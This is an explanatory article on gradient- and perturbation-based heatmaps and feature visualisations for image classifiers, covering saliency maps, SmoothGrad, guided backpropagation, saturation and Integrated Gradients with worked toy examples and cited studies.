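# Gradient-based and perturbation-based visual explanations of image classifiers: heatmaps, synthesised images and hidden-layer features

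## Image classifiers and three kinds of explanatory picture

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a picture and returns a label for it, such as "dog" or "tumour", usually with a probability. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI ID a Cat?* (2025) describes the usual method, in which a neural network learns to recognise cats from millions or billions of example images, without a programmer defining what makes a cat a cat. The finished program is a very long chain of arithmetic with millions of learned numbers, and reading them tells a person almost nothing about why one photograph was labelled "cat" and the next "fox". Visual explanation methods are meant to explain this with another picture. Some mark the parts of the photograph that counted towards the label, and others show what kind of image the network, or a small piece of it, responds to.

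Researchers developed most of these methods for convolutional neural networks, which build up their answer from small local patterns. The methods make heavy use of these networks' internal parts.

### From pixels to a label

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) gives the dimensions of an eight-layer network that is a good example. Its input is a crop of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers in total.

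The first layer has 96 filters. A filter is a small grid of learned weights, here 7 by 7 for each of the three colours. The network places the filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value under it and adds up the products. It then shifts the filter by two pixels and repeats this until it has covered the whole image. A large sum means that the patch under the filter resembles the filter's pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle or a blob of colour. The sums from each filter form a grid called a feature map, so the layer produces 96 feature maps. In the literature, a "unit" is either one such filter or a single neuron in a hidden layer, which is any layer between the input and the output.

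Next, the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, applies ReLU(x) = max(x, 0) to every number in the maps, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Max pooling then moves across each map in steps of two and keeps only the largest value in each 3-by-3 neighbourhood. This shrinks each map to 55 by 55 and loses some detail about exactly where the pattern was. These two operations are much of the reason the network needs explaining. Without them, the layers of weighted sums would reduce to a single weighted sum, and anyone could read a pixel's importance from its weight.

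Layers two to five process the maps from the layer before in a similar way. Layer five outputs 256 maps of 6 by 6 positions, or 9,216 numbers in all. Each number depends on a large area of the original photograph. Next come fully connected layers, in which every unit takes a weighted sum of everything in the layer before. The last of these outputs one number per class. Zeiler and Fergus trained their network on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, so it outputs 1,000 numbers.

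Each of those numbers is a class score, or logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

where S_c is the score of class c and the sum runs over all classes. Suppose a network with three classes gives "dog" a score of 4, "cat" 2 and "ball" 1. Softmax makes the probability of "dog" about 84%. Now lower the other two scores by 2 each and leave "dog" at 4. The probability of "dog" climbs to about 98%, although the evidence for a dog has not changed. For this reason Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, worked with the raw score when they made pictures of a class. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, draws the same line: the logit stands for the evidence for a class, the probability for how likely the class is given the evidence.

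*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) traces this template from LeNet-5, a 1998 network for recognising handwritten digits, to AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012 with five convolutional layers and about 60 million learned parameters. ResNet later increased the depth from about 19 layers to as many as 152. Since 2020, convolutional networks have competed with the vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and relates them to one another through a mechanism called attention. According to *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025), the first popular version reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet, 0.15 points higher than the best convolutional network of the time.

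Convolutional networks are still used, especially where computing power or data are limited. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a seven-billion-parameter vision transformer from Meta and a family of convolutional models that the team trained to imitate it, for use on devices with limited resources. The smallest needs about 5 billion operations for an image of 256 by 256 pixels, compared with 16 billion for a transformer with the same 29 million parameters. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) describes ResNets as still highly competitive, and often the better trade-off on data sets of moderate size.

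Medicine still relies heavily on convolutional networks. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* counted them in 115 of 127 studies and transformers in 25, mostly from 2024 onwards. In the related task of 3D segmentation, where a network labels every point of a scan, *Primus* (2025) found that eight of nine transformer designs failed to beat an equally trained convolutional network on one data set, and all nine failed on another, though its own PrimusV2 matches the best convolutional networks. Transpara, the mammography software used in Sweden's MASAI screening trial, is also a convolutional network. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) ran it on the mammograms of 15,356 women in Germany, where it flagged 102 of the 115 cancers. The software also highlights suspicious regions for the radiologist and scores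 each from 1 to 100.

### The gradient, with the weights held fixed

Training a network means adjusting its weights. For each batch of labelled images, the training program measures how far the softmax probabilities are from the correct answers, calculates how that error would change if each weight changed slightly, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Backpropagation calculates these rates of change. It works from the output back to the input one layer at a time, combining the rates of change by the chain rule of calculus, so a single backward pass gives the derivative for every weight. Zeiler and Fergus stopped training after going through the images 70 times, which took about 12 days on one graphics card.

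To explain a trained network, a researcher freezes the weights and carries the same backward pass down to the pixels. This gives the gradient of the class score with respect to the image. For each pixel value x_i, the derivative ∂S_c/∂x_i is the rate at which the score changes as that value changes slightly. If the derivative for a pixel's red value is 0.02, increasing that value by 1 raises the score by about 0.02.

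Each operation changes the signal differently as it travels back towards the pixels. At a convolution, the signal flows back through the filter's weights. At a ReLU, it passes only where the input was positive. At a max-pooling step, it goes only to the position that held the largest value. Simonyan and colleagues got a number for every pixel from a single backward pass, and the procedure works equally well from any hidden unit instead of a class score.

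### Three pictures, three questions

*A review of visualisation-as-explanation techniques for convolutional neural networks and their evaluation* (Mohamed, Sirlantzis and Howells, 2022) sorts explanatory pictures by whether they concern the network's output layer, input layer or hidden layers. The three kinds are easier to remember by the question a person brings to each.

A heatmap is used to find where in an image the evidence for a class such as "dog" lies. It gives each pixel or region a number, called its attribution, for its importance to that class's score, and people usually lay it over the photograph in colour. Mohamed and colleagues place heatmaps at the output layer because the calculation concerns the output score. The terms saliency map, attribution map, relevance map and sensitivity map can all mean much the same thing as heatmap.

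A synthesised image can show which input would drive the "dog" score highest. In activation maximisation, a program starts from a blank or random image and changes the pixels step by step until the score, or the response of a chosen unit, is as high as it can get. A related method, inversion, makes an image whose hidden-layer activations match those of a given photograph, which shows how much of the photograph that layer has kept. Both methods come under the input layer in the review because the program adjusts the input pixels.

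A hidden-feature display shows what a single unit inside the network responds to. It may be a collection of the image patches that activate the unit most strongly, or a projection of the unit's activity back onto the pixels.

These questions can have different answers even for a single photograph. In a picture of a car that Zeiler and Fergus examined, the most active feature map in the fifth layer responded to text on the car, but the classifier's output depended most on a wheel. Someone who saw only that feature map's visualisation could easily have concluded that the text decided the label.

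The three kinds overlap, however. An image synthesised to activate a hidden unit as strongly as possible also shows what that unit responds to. *Feature Visualization* groups synthesised images and hidden-layer features under one heading and contrasts them with attribution. Mohamed and colleagues concede that some methods work for both hidden and output layers, but they keep the categories separate because each shows different features, which have different uses.

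In *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) also distinguish explanations by scope. A doctor examining one patient's X-ray wants a local explanation, which covers only that sample, while an expert on birds may want the features shared by a whole species. Heatmaps are local. A synthesised class image isn't tied to any particular photograph, so it is little help in finding out why the network misread a given X-ray.

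### Gradients or perturbations

The information in these pictures comes mainly from two sources, the gradient and perturbation. Perturbation means deliberately changing the input, for example by covering a region, and running the network again to see how the score changes.

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that every perturbation needs a separate forward pass through the network, whereas a backward method can get all its numbers from a single backward pass. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, covering one 16-by-16-pixel square at a time without overlap takes 196 forward passes, and covering every pixel separately takes 50,176. However, a perturbation method may need only the network's outputs, while computing a gradient requires access to the weights and layers. Wan and colleagues therefore call perturbation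 suitable for black-box models. A hospital that licenses a classifier from a vendor could probe it this way without the vendor's help.

A gradient measures how the classifier's output responds to tiny changes in the image, while covering a region tests a large change, whose effect depends partly on what replaces the covered pixels.

This division cuts across the three kinds of picture:

| Picture | From gradients | From perturbations |
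|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | The derivative of the class score at each pixel | The fall in the class score after covering a patch |
| Synthesised image | Many small steps along the gradient of a score | Random alterations, keeping those that raise the score |
| Hidden-feature display | A signal traced back from one unit to the pixels | The fall in one unit's response after covering a patch |

The table simplifies the field, and some methods don't fit it neatly. Several send a modified signal back through the network instead of the true gradient, so Shrikumar and colleagues use the broader term "backpropagation-based approaches". The simplest way to display a hidden feature, searching a photograph collection for images that excite a unit, uses neither gradients nor perturbations. It requires only the unit's activations.

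### Origins

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) named activation maximisation in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They tried it on deep belief networks and stacked autoencoders, layered networks that learn without labels, using handwritten digits and small patches of natural images. Two papers in 2013 brought gradient and perturbation heatmaps to large convolutional classifiers. Zeiler and Fergus projected the activity of hidden units back to the pixels with a "deconvolutional" network. They also moved a grey square across photographs and recorded how the class probability fell. Simonyan and colleagues published the first class image and the first saliency map for an ImageNet convolutional network. They also showed that the deconvolutional projection is equivalent to computing a gradient, except in how it treats ReLUs.

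### A three-pixel test

A heatmap of a real photograph is hard to mark right or wrong, because nobody knows in advance which pixels the network used. A toy function gets round this. Shrikumar and colleagues drew a tiny network with two inputs whose output stops rising once there is enough evidence. Add a third input that the network ignores, and it becomes

f(x1, x2, x3) = min(1, x1 + x2) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)

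The three inputs can be read as pixels, with 1 for present and 0 for absent, and the image to explain is (1, 1, 1). The ReLU's input is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so its output is 0 and the score is 1. An empty image, (0, 0, 0), scores 0. Either pixel 1 or pixel 2 alone is enough for a score of 1, and both together still score 1. They carry duplicate evidence, like two visible ears when one would be enough to identify a dog. Pixel 3 never affects the score.

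A heatmap of (1, 1, 1) should give pixel 3 zero. Pixels 1 and 2 are interchangeable, which suggests giving them equal values. If the attributions must also add up to the score of the image minus the score of the empty image, a property called completeness, the only possible heatmap is (1/2, 1/2, 0). But removing only pixel 1 or only pixel 2 leaves the score unchanged, so (0, 0, 0) is also correct if the heatmap is meant to show what each pixel adds when the others stay. The zeros mislead a viewer who takes them to mean that pixels 1 and 2 contribute nothing to the score.

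An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the network actually uses, which is separate from whether it looks right to a human. Mohamed and colleagues warn that some of the most visually appealing methods are unreliable and amount to simple feature or edge detectors. A crisp outline of a dog can look convincing even if the network did not rely on the outline. They also point out that even a perfect outline of the whole object would not show which parts of it mattered for the label. The computation of f fits on one line, so anyone can check a method's three numbers against it. This test is harder than it looks. Shrikumar and colleagues drew their network to show that gradients and one-at-a-time perturbations both fail on it.

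## Gradients at the pixels

### The saliency map

A deep network's class score is not a weighted sum of the pixels, but Simonyan and colleagues approximated it by one in the neighbourhood of a single image I₀, so that the size of each weight could serve as its pixel's importance. They used the first-order Taylor expansion of the score:

S_c(I) ≈ S_c(I₀) + w·(I − I₀), where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀

The approximation is good only for images very close to I₀. Its weights are the gradient, so one backward pass supplies them all. A colour photograph has three derivatives per pixel, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the one with the largest magnitude:

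M_ij = max_k |∂S_c/∂I_ijk|, where k runs over red, green and blue

A pixel with derivatives of −0.05, 0.02 and 0.01 therefore gets 0.05. The grid of these values is the saliency map. A bright spot marks a pixel where a small change would raise or lower the score a lot.

Taking the magnitude discards the sign, and whether that helps depends on the images. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) got clearer maps on ImageNet by discarding it. They suggest that a dark ball on a bright background and a white ball on a dark one produce derivatives of opposite sign, although both are balls. The handwritten digits in MNIST are always white on black, so the sign is informative there. A few pixels also tend to have far larger derivatives than the rest, and the map can come out almost black unless the program caps them, for example at the 99th percentile.

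Simonyan and colleagues tested their maps in the localisation contest of the 2013 ImageNet challenge (ILSVRC-2013), where a program names up to five classes for a photograph and draws a box around each object. They took the brightest 5% of pixels in the saliency map as samples of the object's colours and the dimmest 30% as samples of the background. A segmentation program then used these colours to divide the photograph into foreground and background, and they drew the box around the largest connected piece of foreground. The error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. This was respectable for a network trained only on class labels, without boxes. Their entry from the year before, which was trained with boxes, had an error rate of 50.0%.

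The result shows that the brightest pixels usually fell on the object, but not how much of the object the saliency map covered, because the colour segmentation filled in the rest. Simonyan and colleagues added the segmentation because a saliency map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object.

### Why raw maps look noisy

Raw saliency maps are full of scattered bright specks that don't correspond to anything a person would pick out. Smilkov and colleagues admit that the specks could be accurate, since a network might depend on scattered pixels, but they think it more likely that the derivative fluctuates sharply between images that look identical. To check, they added noise too faint to see to a photograph and moved in small steps from the original to the noisy version. The network labelled every image along the way correctly, yet the derivatives for one pixel's red, green and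 blue values varied widely.

There is a theoretical reason to expect this of deep ReLU networks. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) plots the derivative of the output at 256 evenly spaced inputs for networks that take a single number as input. With one hidden layer, the derivative resembled a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives, but with 24 layers it resembled white noise.

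The cause is the on-off switching of the ReLUs. For a typical pair of inputs, half the ReLUs in a layer are on for each input, but only a quarter are on for both. At each layer, therefore, only half the routes open for one input are also open for the other. The correlation between the two gradients falls as 1/2^L over L layers, to less than 0.001 after ten. ResNets have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. With these, and with batch normalisation to keep each layer's signals on a standard scale, the correlation falls only about as fast as 1/√L, to around 0.1 after 100 layers.

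Balduzzi and colleagues wanted to explain why very deep networks are hard to train, and their analysis covers untrained, fully connected networks. They expect gradient shattering to lessen during training. Their analysis makes noisy maps unsurprising, but it can't establish how much of the noise in a trained classifier's map comes from shattering.

### SmoothGrad

If the gradient at one point is erratic, an average over nearby points should be steadier. SmoothGrad makes n noisy copies of the image, computes a map for each and averages them:

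M̂_c(x) = (1/n) Σ_k M_c(x + ε_k), with each ε_k drawn from a normal distribution N(0, σ²)

Smilkov and colleagues got their best maps with a noise level σ of 10% to 20% of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values. They saw little further change beyond 50 noisy copies. One map therefore takes about 50 forward and backward passes instead of one. The same averaging also works with other gradient methods.

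The evidence for SmoothGrad in the original paper is visual. Across 200 random images, its maps looked more coherent than plain gradients, especially where the object stood against a uniform background. There was no ground truth to score them against, so a tidier map might just be a blurrier account of the same network. The added noise can also push samples outside the range of valid pixel values, for example by making a white pixel brighter than white. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the remaining speckle to these invalid images and puts the proportion of this "inherent noise" as high as 12.62%.

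### Three rules at a ReLU

Another way to clean up the map is to change the backward pass itself. Three well-known methods differ only in what they do at a ReLU. The gradient lets the signal through wherever the ReLU's input was positive on the forward pass. DeconvNet, the deconvolutional network of Zeiler and Fergus, ignores the forward pass and lets through whatever part of the backward signal is positive. Guided backpropagation, introduced in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), requires both. With y for the forward input and R for the incoming backward signal:

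- gradient: R if y > 0, otherwise 0
- DeconvNet: R if R > 0, otherwise 0
- guided backpropagation: R if y > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0

Take three ReLUs with forward inputs 2, −1 and 3, and let the signals −1, 4 and 5 arrive from the layer above:

| | First ReLU | Second ReLU | Third ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward input | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Incoming signal | −1 | 4 | 5 |
| Gradient | −1 | 0 | 5 |
| DeconvNet | 0 | 4 | 5 |
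| Guided backpropagation | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Only the first of the three methods computes a true derivative. The first ReLU was on, and raising its output would lower the class score, so −1 is the right value. The other two methods set it to 0, so they can miss evidence against a class. DeconvNet also passes back 4 through the second ReLU, which was off and contributed nothing to the score. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a stricter rule, RectGrad, which passes the signal only where its product with the ReLU's output exceeds a threshold. The products here are −2, 0 and 15, so a threshold of 10 would leave (0, 0, 5).

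Guided backpropagation produces much crisper pictures than the gradient, often with clean outlines of eyes, fur and edges. Smilkov and colleagues compared four kinds of map and found that those from guided backpropagation were the sharpest but the worst at distinguishing two objects in a photograph, such as a cat and a dog. They could not explain this weakness.

### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

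Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out the reason. They started with a network that cannot have learned anything: one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a layer of class scores, with every weight drawn at random. Consider one small patch y of the image. Filter i has weights w_i, and v_i is the weight that connects its response to the class score. Apart from scaling, the signal that comes back to the patch is

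Σ_i h(v_i) w_i, summed over the filters with w_i·y > 0

For the gradient, h(v) = v. The random v_i are as often negative as positive, so they cancel on average and the map is noise. For guided backpropagation, h(v) = max(v, 0), which leaves no negative values to cancel the positive ones. Every filter in the sum also has a positive product with the patch y, and therefore a positive component along y. In all other directions the random filters cancel one another, so their average points along y and reproduces the patch at the pixels. The same happens to every other patch, and the map as a whole reproduces the photograph. The class affects the map only through the v_i, whose positive parts have the same average for every class, so the map is the same for "dog" and "cat".

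The argument holds only if there are enough filters for the averages to converge. Fewer are needed when the filters are small. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, about a thousand are enough for an error below 0.1. In a fully connected network, where each hidden unit takes the whole image as input, 70,000 hidden units still produced a worse picture than 64 convolutional filters.

DeconvNet drops the condition w_i·y > 0, so in this simple network it produces only noise. Max pooling restores the condition, because the largest response in a neighbourhood is nearly always positive. This fits the finding in *Striving for Simplicity* that DeconvNet failed completely without the recorded positions of the pooling maxima, while guided backpropagation worked equally well with or without them.

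In a trained network, the filters respond to edges and similar patterns, so only the parts of the image that contain them reappear in the map. Nie and colleagues argue that this filtering is still the same for every class. Their theoretical support is weaker here, since it rests on the similar weight distributions of two randomly chosen units in VGG-16, a 16-layer network, but their experiments agree with the claim. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, they picked two classes at random and measured the distance between the maps for those classes. The distance was much smaller for guided backpropagation and DeconvNet than for the gradient. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed markedly, while the other two stayed almost the same.

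A large distance between maps is weak evidence for the gradient, though, because its maps also differed greatly between classes in an untrained VGG-16, where they are noise. The measurements are evidence against guided backpropagation as an explanation of a label, but they don't establish that the gradient is a good explanation.

### Gradient times input

A derivative measures sensitivity, and a viewer usually wants to know about contribution. In a weighted sum, a pixel with value x_i and weight w_i contributes x_i·w_i to the total. Gradient times input carries this over to networks:

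a_i = x_i · ∂S_c/∂x_i

Gradient × input requires one backward pass and a multiplication. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe it as a first-order Taylor estimate of how the score would change if the input were set to zero. The method therefore uses zero as its baseline, the value that represents missing input, even though the user never chose one.

If zero encodes black, multiplying the gradient by the input gives a black pixel an attribution of zero, whatever its derivative. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background, where the heatmap can never highlight the ball. The multiplication also copies the photograph's own edges into the map, which may account for some of the extra sharpness.

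The product of gradient and input can also jump. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with a single ReLU whose output is max(x − 10, 0). As x increases from 9.9 to 10.1, the output rises only from 0 to 0.1, but the derivative changes from 0 to 1 and the attribution jumps from 0 to 10.1.

### Saturation

All these methods fail in the same way on the test function f(x1, x2, x3) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2). At the image (1, 1, 1), the ReLU's input is −1, so it is off and passes nothing back. The gradient is therefore (0, 0, 0), and multiplying it by the input still gives (0, 0, 0). DeconvNet ignores whether the ReLU was on, but it discards negative signals, and the signal arriving here is −1 because the function subtracts the ReLU's output. Guided backpropagation discards the signal both because the ReLU was off and because the signal is negative.

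These zeros are correct as derivatives, since no small change to any pixel affects the score, but the heatmap no longer separates pixels 1 and 2 from pixel 3. For a fainter image, (0.3, 0.3, 1), the score is 0.6, the gradient is (1, 1, 0) and gradient times input gives (0.3, 0.3, 0), which adds up to the score. The heatmap goes blank when the evidence increases enough for the score to reach its ceiling, a problem called saturation.

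SmoothGrad barely helps. The gradient is nonzero only where x1 + x2 is below 1, so the noise on the two pixels must add up to less than −1. With σ at 0.2, the top of the recommended range, this happens in about one noisy copy in 5,000, so the average over 50 copies is almost always (0, 0, 0). Raising σ to 0.5 gives about (0.08, 0.08, 0) on average. The two pixels now stand out from the third, but their values depend mostly on how much noise the user added. Integrated Gradients moves further from the image in a more systematic way, adding up gradients along a path from an empty image to the real one.

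### Which output to differentiate

All the maps so far start from the raw class score. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, object that the classifier's decisions don't determine the gradient of that score. Add the same function g of the image to every class score, and softmax cancels it:

exp(S_c + g) / Σ_k exp(S_k + g) = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

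Adding the same function g(x) to every class score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged for every image x, but it changes the gradient of each score from ∇S_c to ∇S_c + ∇g. Since g can be any differentiable function, the gradient map for a given image can be changed to any pattern without affecting the classifier's predictions.

Lerma and Lucas demonstrated this on VGG19, a 19-layer relative of VGG-16, in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023). They increased every class score by ten times the total activation at the top-left position of the last pooling layer. They made heatmaps with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer instead of at the pixels. The heatmap for a football moved from the ball to the top-left corner, and the heatmaps for a maze and a dog moved there too. Heatmaps computed from the probabilities didn't change. Further training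 wouldn't remove the added term, because the training error depends only on the probabilities.

Ordinary training includes no such term, so the objection shows only that score gradients can mislead. To explain why the gradients of ordinary networks look as sensible as they do, Srinivas and Fleuret propose that exp(S_c) acts as a rough, unnormalised model of how likely an image is among images of class c. The gradient would then point towards more typical images of the class, and would not necessarily highlight the features that separate it from other classes.

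They tested the idea with 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Training that improved this implicit model of the images also made the gradients look cleaner and better at finding pixels that could be replaced without hurting accuracy. However, the network's own accuracy fell from 78.01% to 72.20%. Surprisingly, its gradients were also better than the original network's at finding the pixels that were unimportant to the original network. If a second network's gradients explain the first network better than its own do, the second network's gradients must depend a good deal on the photographs and less on the particular classifier.

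Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using score gradients for interpretation. The obvious alternative is the gradient of the probability:

∇P_c = P_c (∇S_c − Σ_k P_k ∇S_k)

Any shared ∇g cancels inside the bracket. But as P_c approaches 1, the expression approaches zero, so the map fades on the images the classifier is most confident about. Srinivas and Fleuret note the same weakness in the gradient of the training loss, where leftover noise can then dominate. They also show that adding a tiny, rapid oscillation to the loss can greatly change its gradient while barely changing its value.

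A difference of scores avoids both the shared term and the fading caused by softmax. Shrikumar and colleagues (2016) subtract the average over all classes from the final layer's weights, which amounts to explaining S_c minus the mean score. To explain why the label was "dog" and not "cat", it is better to differentiate S_dog − S_cat than S_dog alone. The raw score can still be used to find what raises "dog" at all, but some of that may raise every other class equally.

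### Networks trained against adversarial changes

Research in 2026 has examined the network's training as a source of noise in gradient maps. In adversarial training, a program alters each training image slightly to raise the network's error as much as possible, and the network learns from the altered copy. Usually no pixel value may change by more than a small limit ε. Researchers had noticed for years that networks trained this way have cleaner gradients, with most of the map near zero.

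A score that is a weighted sum of the pixels shows why. The worst alteration moves every pixel by ε in the direction that lowers the score, for a total drop of ε·Σ|w_i|. To resist it, training must keep the sum of the absolute weights small, and a penalty on that sum tends to push many weights to zero. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and two classes. The proof covers a close variant of adversarial training, in the limit as the data and network width grow and the perturbation budget shrinks. Among the classifiers with the lowest possible error, this training selects one that keeps the average sum of absolute derivatives low, balanced against a measure of complexity.

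In deeper networks (ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet), even a small budget that left accuracy about the same made the gradients smaller and sparser, as the theory suggests. Sparsity did not increase when Lunk and colleagues limited the overall Euclidean size of the alteration instead of the change to each pixel. This also fits the theory, because the penalty is then no longer a sum of absolute values.

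Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, measured what else adversarial training changes. The table gives their results for plain gradients, first for the ordinary network and then for the adversarially trained one. The Gini index is higher when fewer pixels hold most of the attribution. Instability is higher when the map changes a lot relative to the network's outputs. They measured faithfulness by replacing the top-ranked pixels and recording how much accuracy fell, so a higher score is better.

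| Data set | Accuracy | Gini index | Instability | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST (clothing) | 89.9% → 79.9% | 0.54 → 0.74 | 11.03 → 13.12 | 0.22 → 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% → 80.5% | 0.49 → 0.68 | 2.33 → 2.55 | 0.20 → 0.23 |
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) | 96.3% → 70.8% | 0.51 → 0.53 | 2.74 → 2.88 | 0.13 → 0.13 |

The maps became more concentrated and changed less when Bhusal and colleagues added visible noise to the image. But their faithfulness barely changed, so a sparse map isn't necessarily a more accurate one. The cleaner map also comes from a different network, which misclassifies 29% of ImageNette images instead of 4%, so it can't explain the decisions of a classifier already in use.

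Bhusal and colleagues then added a step that blurs the feature maps early in the adversarially trained network. Instability fell on all three data sets, though it stayed above the ordinary network's, and faithfulness on ImageNette rose to 0.19. They also asked 65 graduate students with computer vision experience to rate on a five-point scale whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision. The average rating was 2.08 for the ordinary network, 2.99 after adversarial training and 3.33 with the blurring added. These ratings record the students' impressions of the maps, since none of them had to use a map to predict what the network would do.

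## Integrated Gradients and the choice of baseline

### Two axioms

When a heatmap looks wrong, either the network or the method that made the heatmap may be at fault. Checking the heatmap by removing the highlighted pixels adds a third possibility, since the score may fall only because the network never saw such damaged images in training. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) could not think of an experiment that would distinguish these possibilities, so in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* they decided which properties an attribution method should have and looked for a method that had them.

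The first axiom is sensitivity. If an image and a baseline differ in only one pixel and the network gives them different scores, that pixel must get a nonzero attribution. The gradient violates this when the score has saturated. The axiom also requires an attribution of zero for any input that does not affect the network's score.

The other axiom, implementation invariance, requires that two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions, even if their layers differ. The gradient satisfies it because a derivative depends only on the function. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, covered in the next section, avoid the saturation problem by using large steps in place of derivatives. However, Sundararajan and colleagues show with a small counterexample that both methods violate implementation invariance.

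### Adding up gradients along a path

Integrated Gradients (IG) satisfies both axioms. It starts from a baseline x′, moves in a straight line to the image x, and averages the gradient over all the images in between:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

F is the output to explain, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input image. With a black baseline, the images in between are darkened copies of the input.

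Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the score along the path. By the chain rule,

g′(α) = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) · ∂F/∂x_i

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). Integrating the right side term by term gives the sum of the IG attributions, so this sum equals F(x) − F(x′). The result still holds for ReLU networks, despite their kinks, because the derivative exists almost everywhere. Completeness also guarantees the first part of sensitivity, because if only one pixel differs from the baseline, its attribution must equal the whole change in score.

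In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over m steps:

IG_i(x) ≈ (x_i − x′_i) · (1/m) · Σ_k ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂x_i, for k = 1 to m

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the integral. They advise checking that the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′) and using more steps if they don't. IG is still used in medical imaging. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) calls it a benchmark for faithfulness but cautions that too few steps can leave the results sensitive to differences in staining and scanners.

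With (0, 0, 0) as the baseline, the path to (1, 1, 1) consists of the points (α, α, α), and the test function's score along it is min(1, 2α). The gradient is (1, 1, 0) up to α = 1/2 and (0, 0, 0) after that. The average gradient is therefore (0.5, 0.5, 0), and since every pixel moves by 1, these are also the attributions. They add up to the score of 1. The sum with 20 steps gives 0.45 for each of the first two pixels, so the total is 10% too low. With 300 steps, it gives 0.497 for each.

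Other paths also give complete attributions. If pixel 1 reaches its full value before pixel 2 starts to change, the result is (1, 0, 0), and the opposite order gives (0, 1, 0). Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only fixed path that always gives equal credit to interchangeable inputs with equal values. Averaging over all the orders, as Shapley values do, also treats such inputs equally but can disagree with IG. For min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), IG gives all the credit to x1, while the average gives half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

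### What counts as "nothing there"

The factor (x_i − x′_i) is zero for any pixel that matches the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image, which most classifiers score near zero. With this baseline, black pixels get no attribution, as with gradient times input. *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a photograph of a black beetle, where IG highlighted the bright background but not the centre of the beetle.

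Integrated Gradients gives no credit to pixels that match the baseline. This is reasonable where the baseline colour represents absence, but many objects are black, and a black baseline gives them no credit either. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) illustrate the problem with a medical record in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*. A blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, yet with a baseline of zero it would get no importance in a prediction that the patient is at risk.

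Sturmfels and colleagues compare several other baselines for photographs, each with its own drawback. One sets every pixel to whichever end of its range is further from its original value. This gives every pixel credit, but the resulting image contains a lot of information about the photograph and hardly represents absence. A blurred copy represents missing information more naturally, but pixels that resemble their neighbours barely change under blurring and so get little credit. A baseline of random noise will match the image at a few pixels by chance.

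Averaging over several baselines reduces such accidents. XRAI averages over a black and a white image. A pixel's distances from black and from white always add up to the full range of pixel values, so every pixel gets the same total weight. Expected Gradients, from *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), draws its baselines from the training data. Each sample pairs a random training image with a random point on the line from that image to the image being explained. On average, the attributions add up to the explained image's score minus the mean score of the training images.

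### Blurred and guided paths

*Attribution in Scale and Space* (Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, 2020) also changed the path. Its method, Blur IG, starts from a completely blurred copy of the photograph and gradually sharpens it. The user chooses only a maximum blur strong enough to remove the content, instead of a baseline image. Unlike a path that starts from noise, blurring also can't create new bright or dark spots that the network may respond to as if they were features of the photograph.

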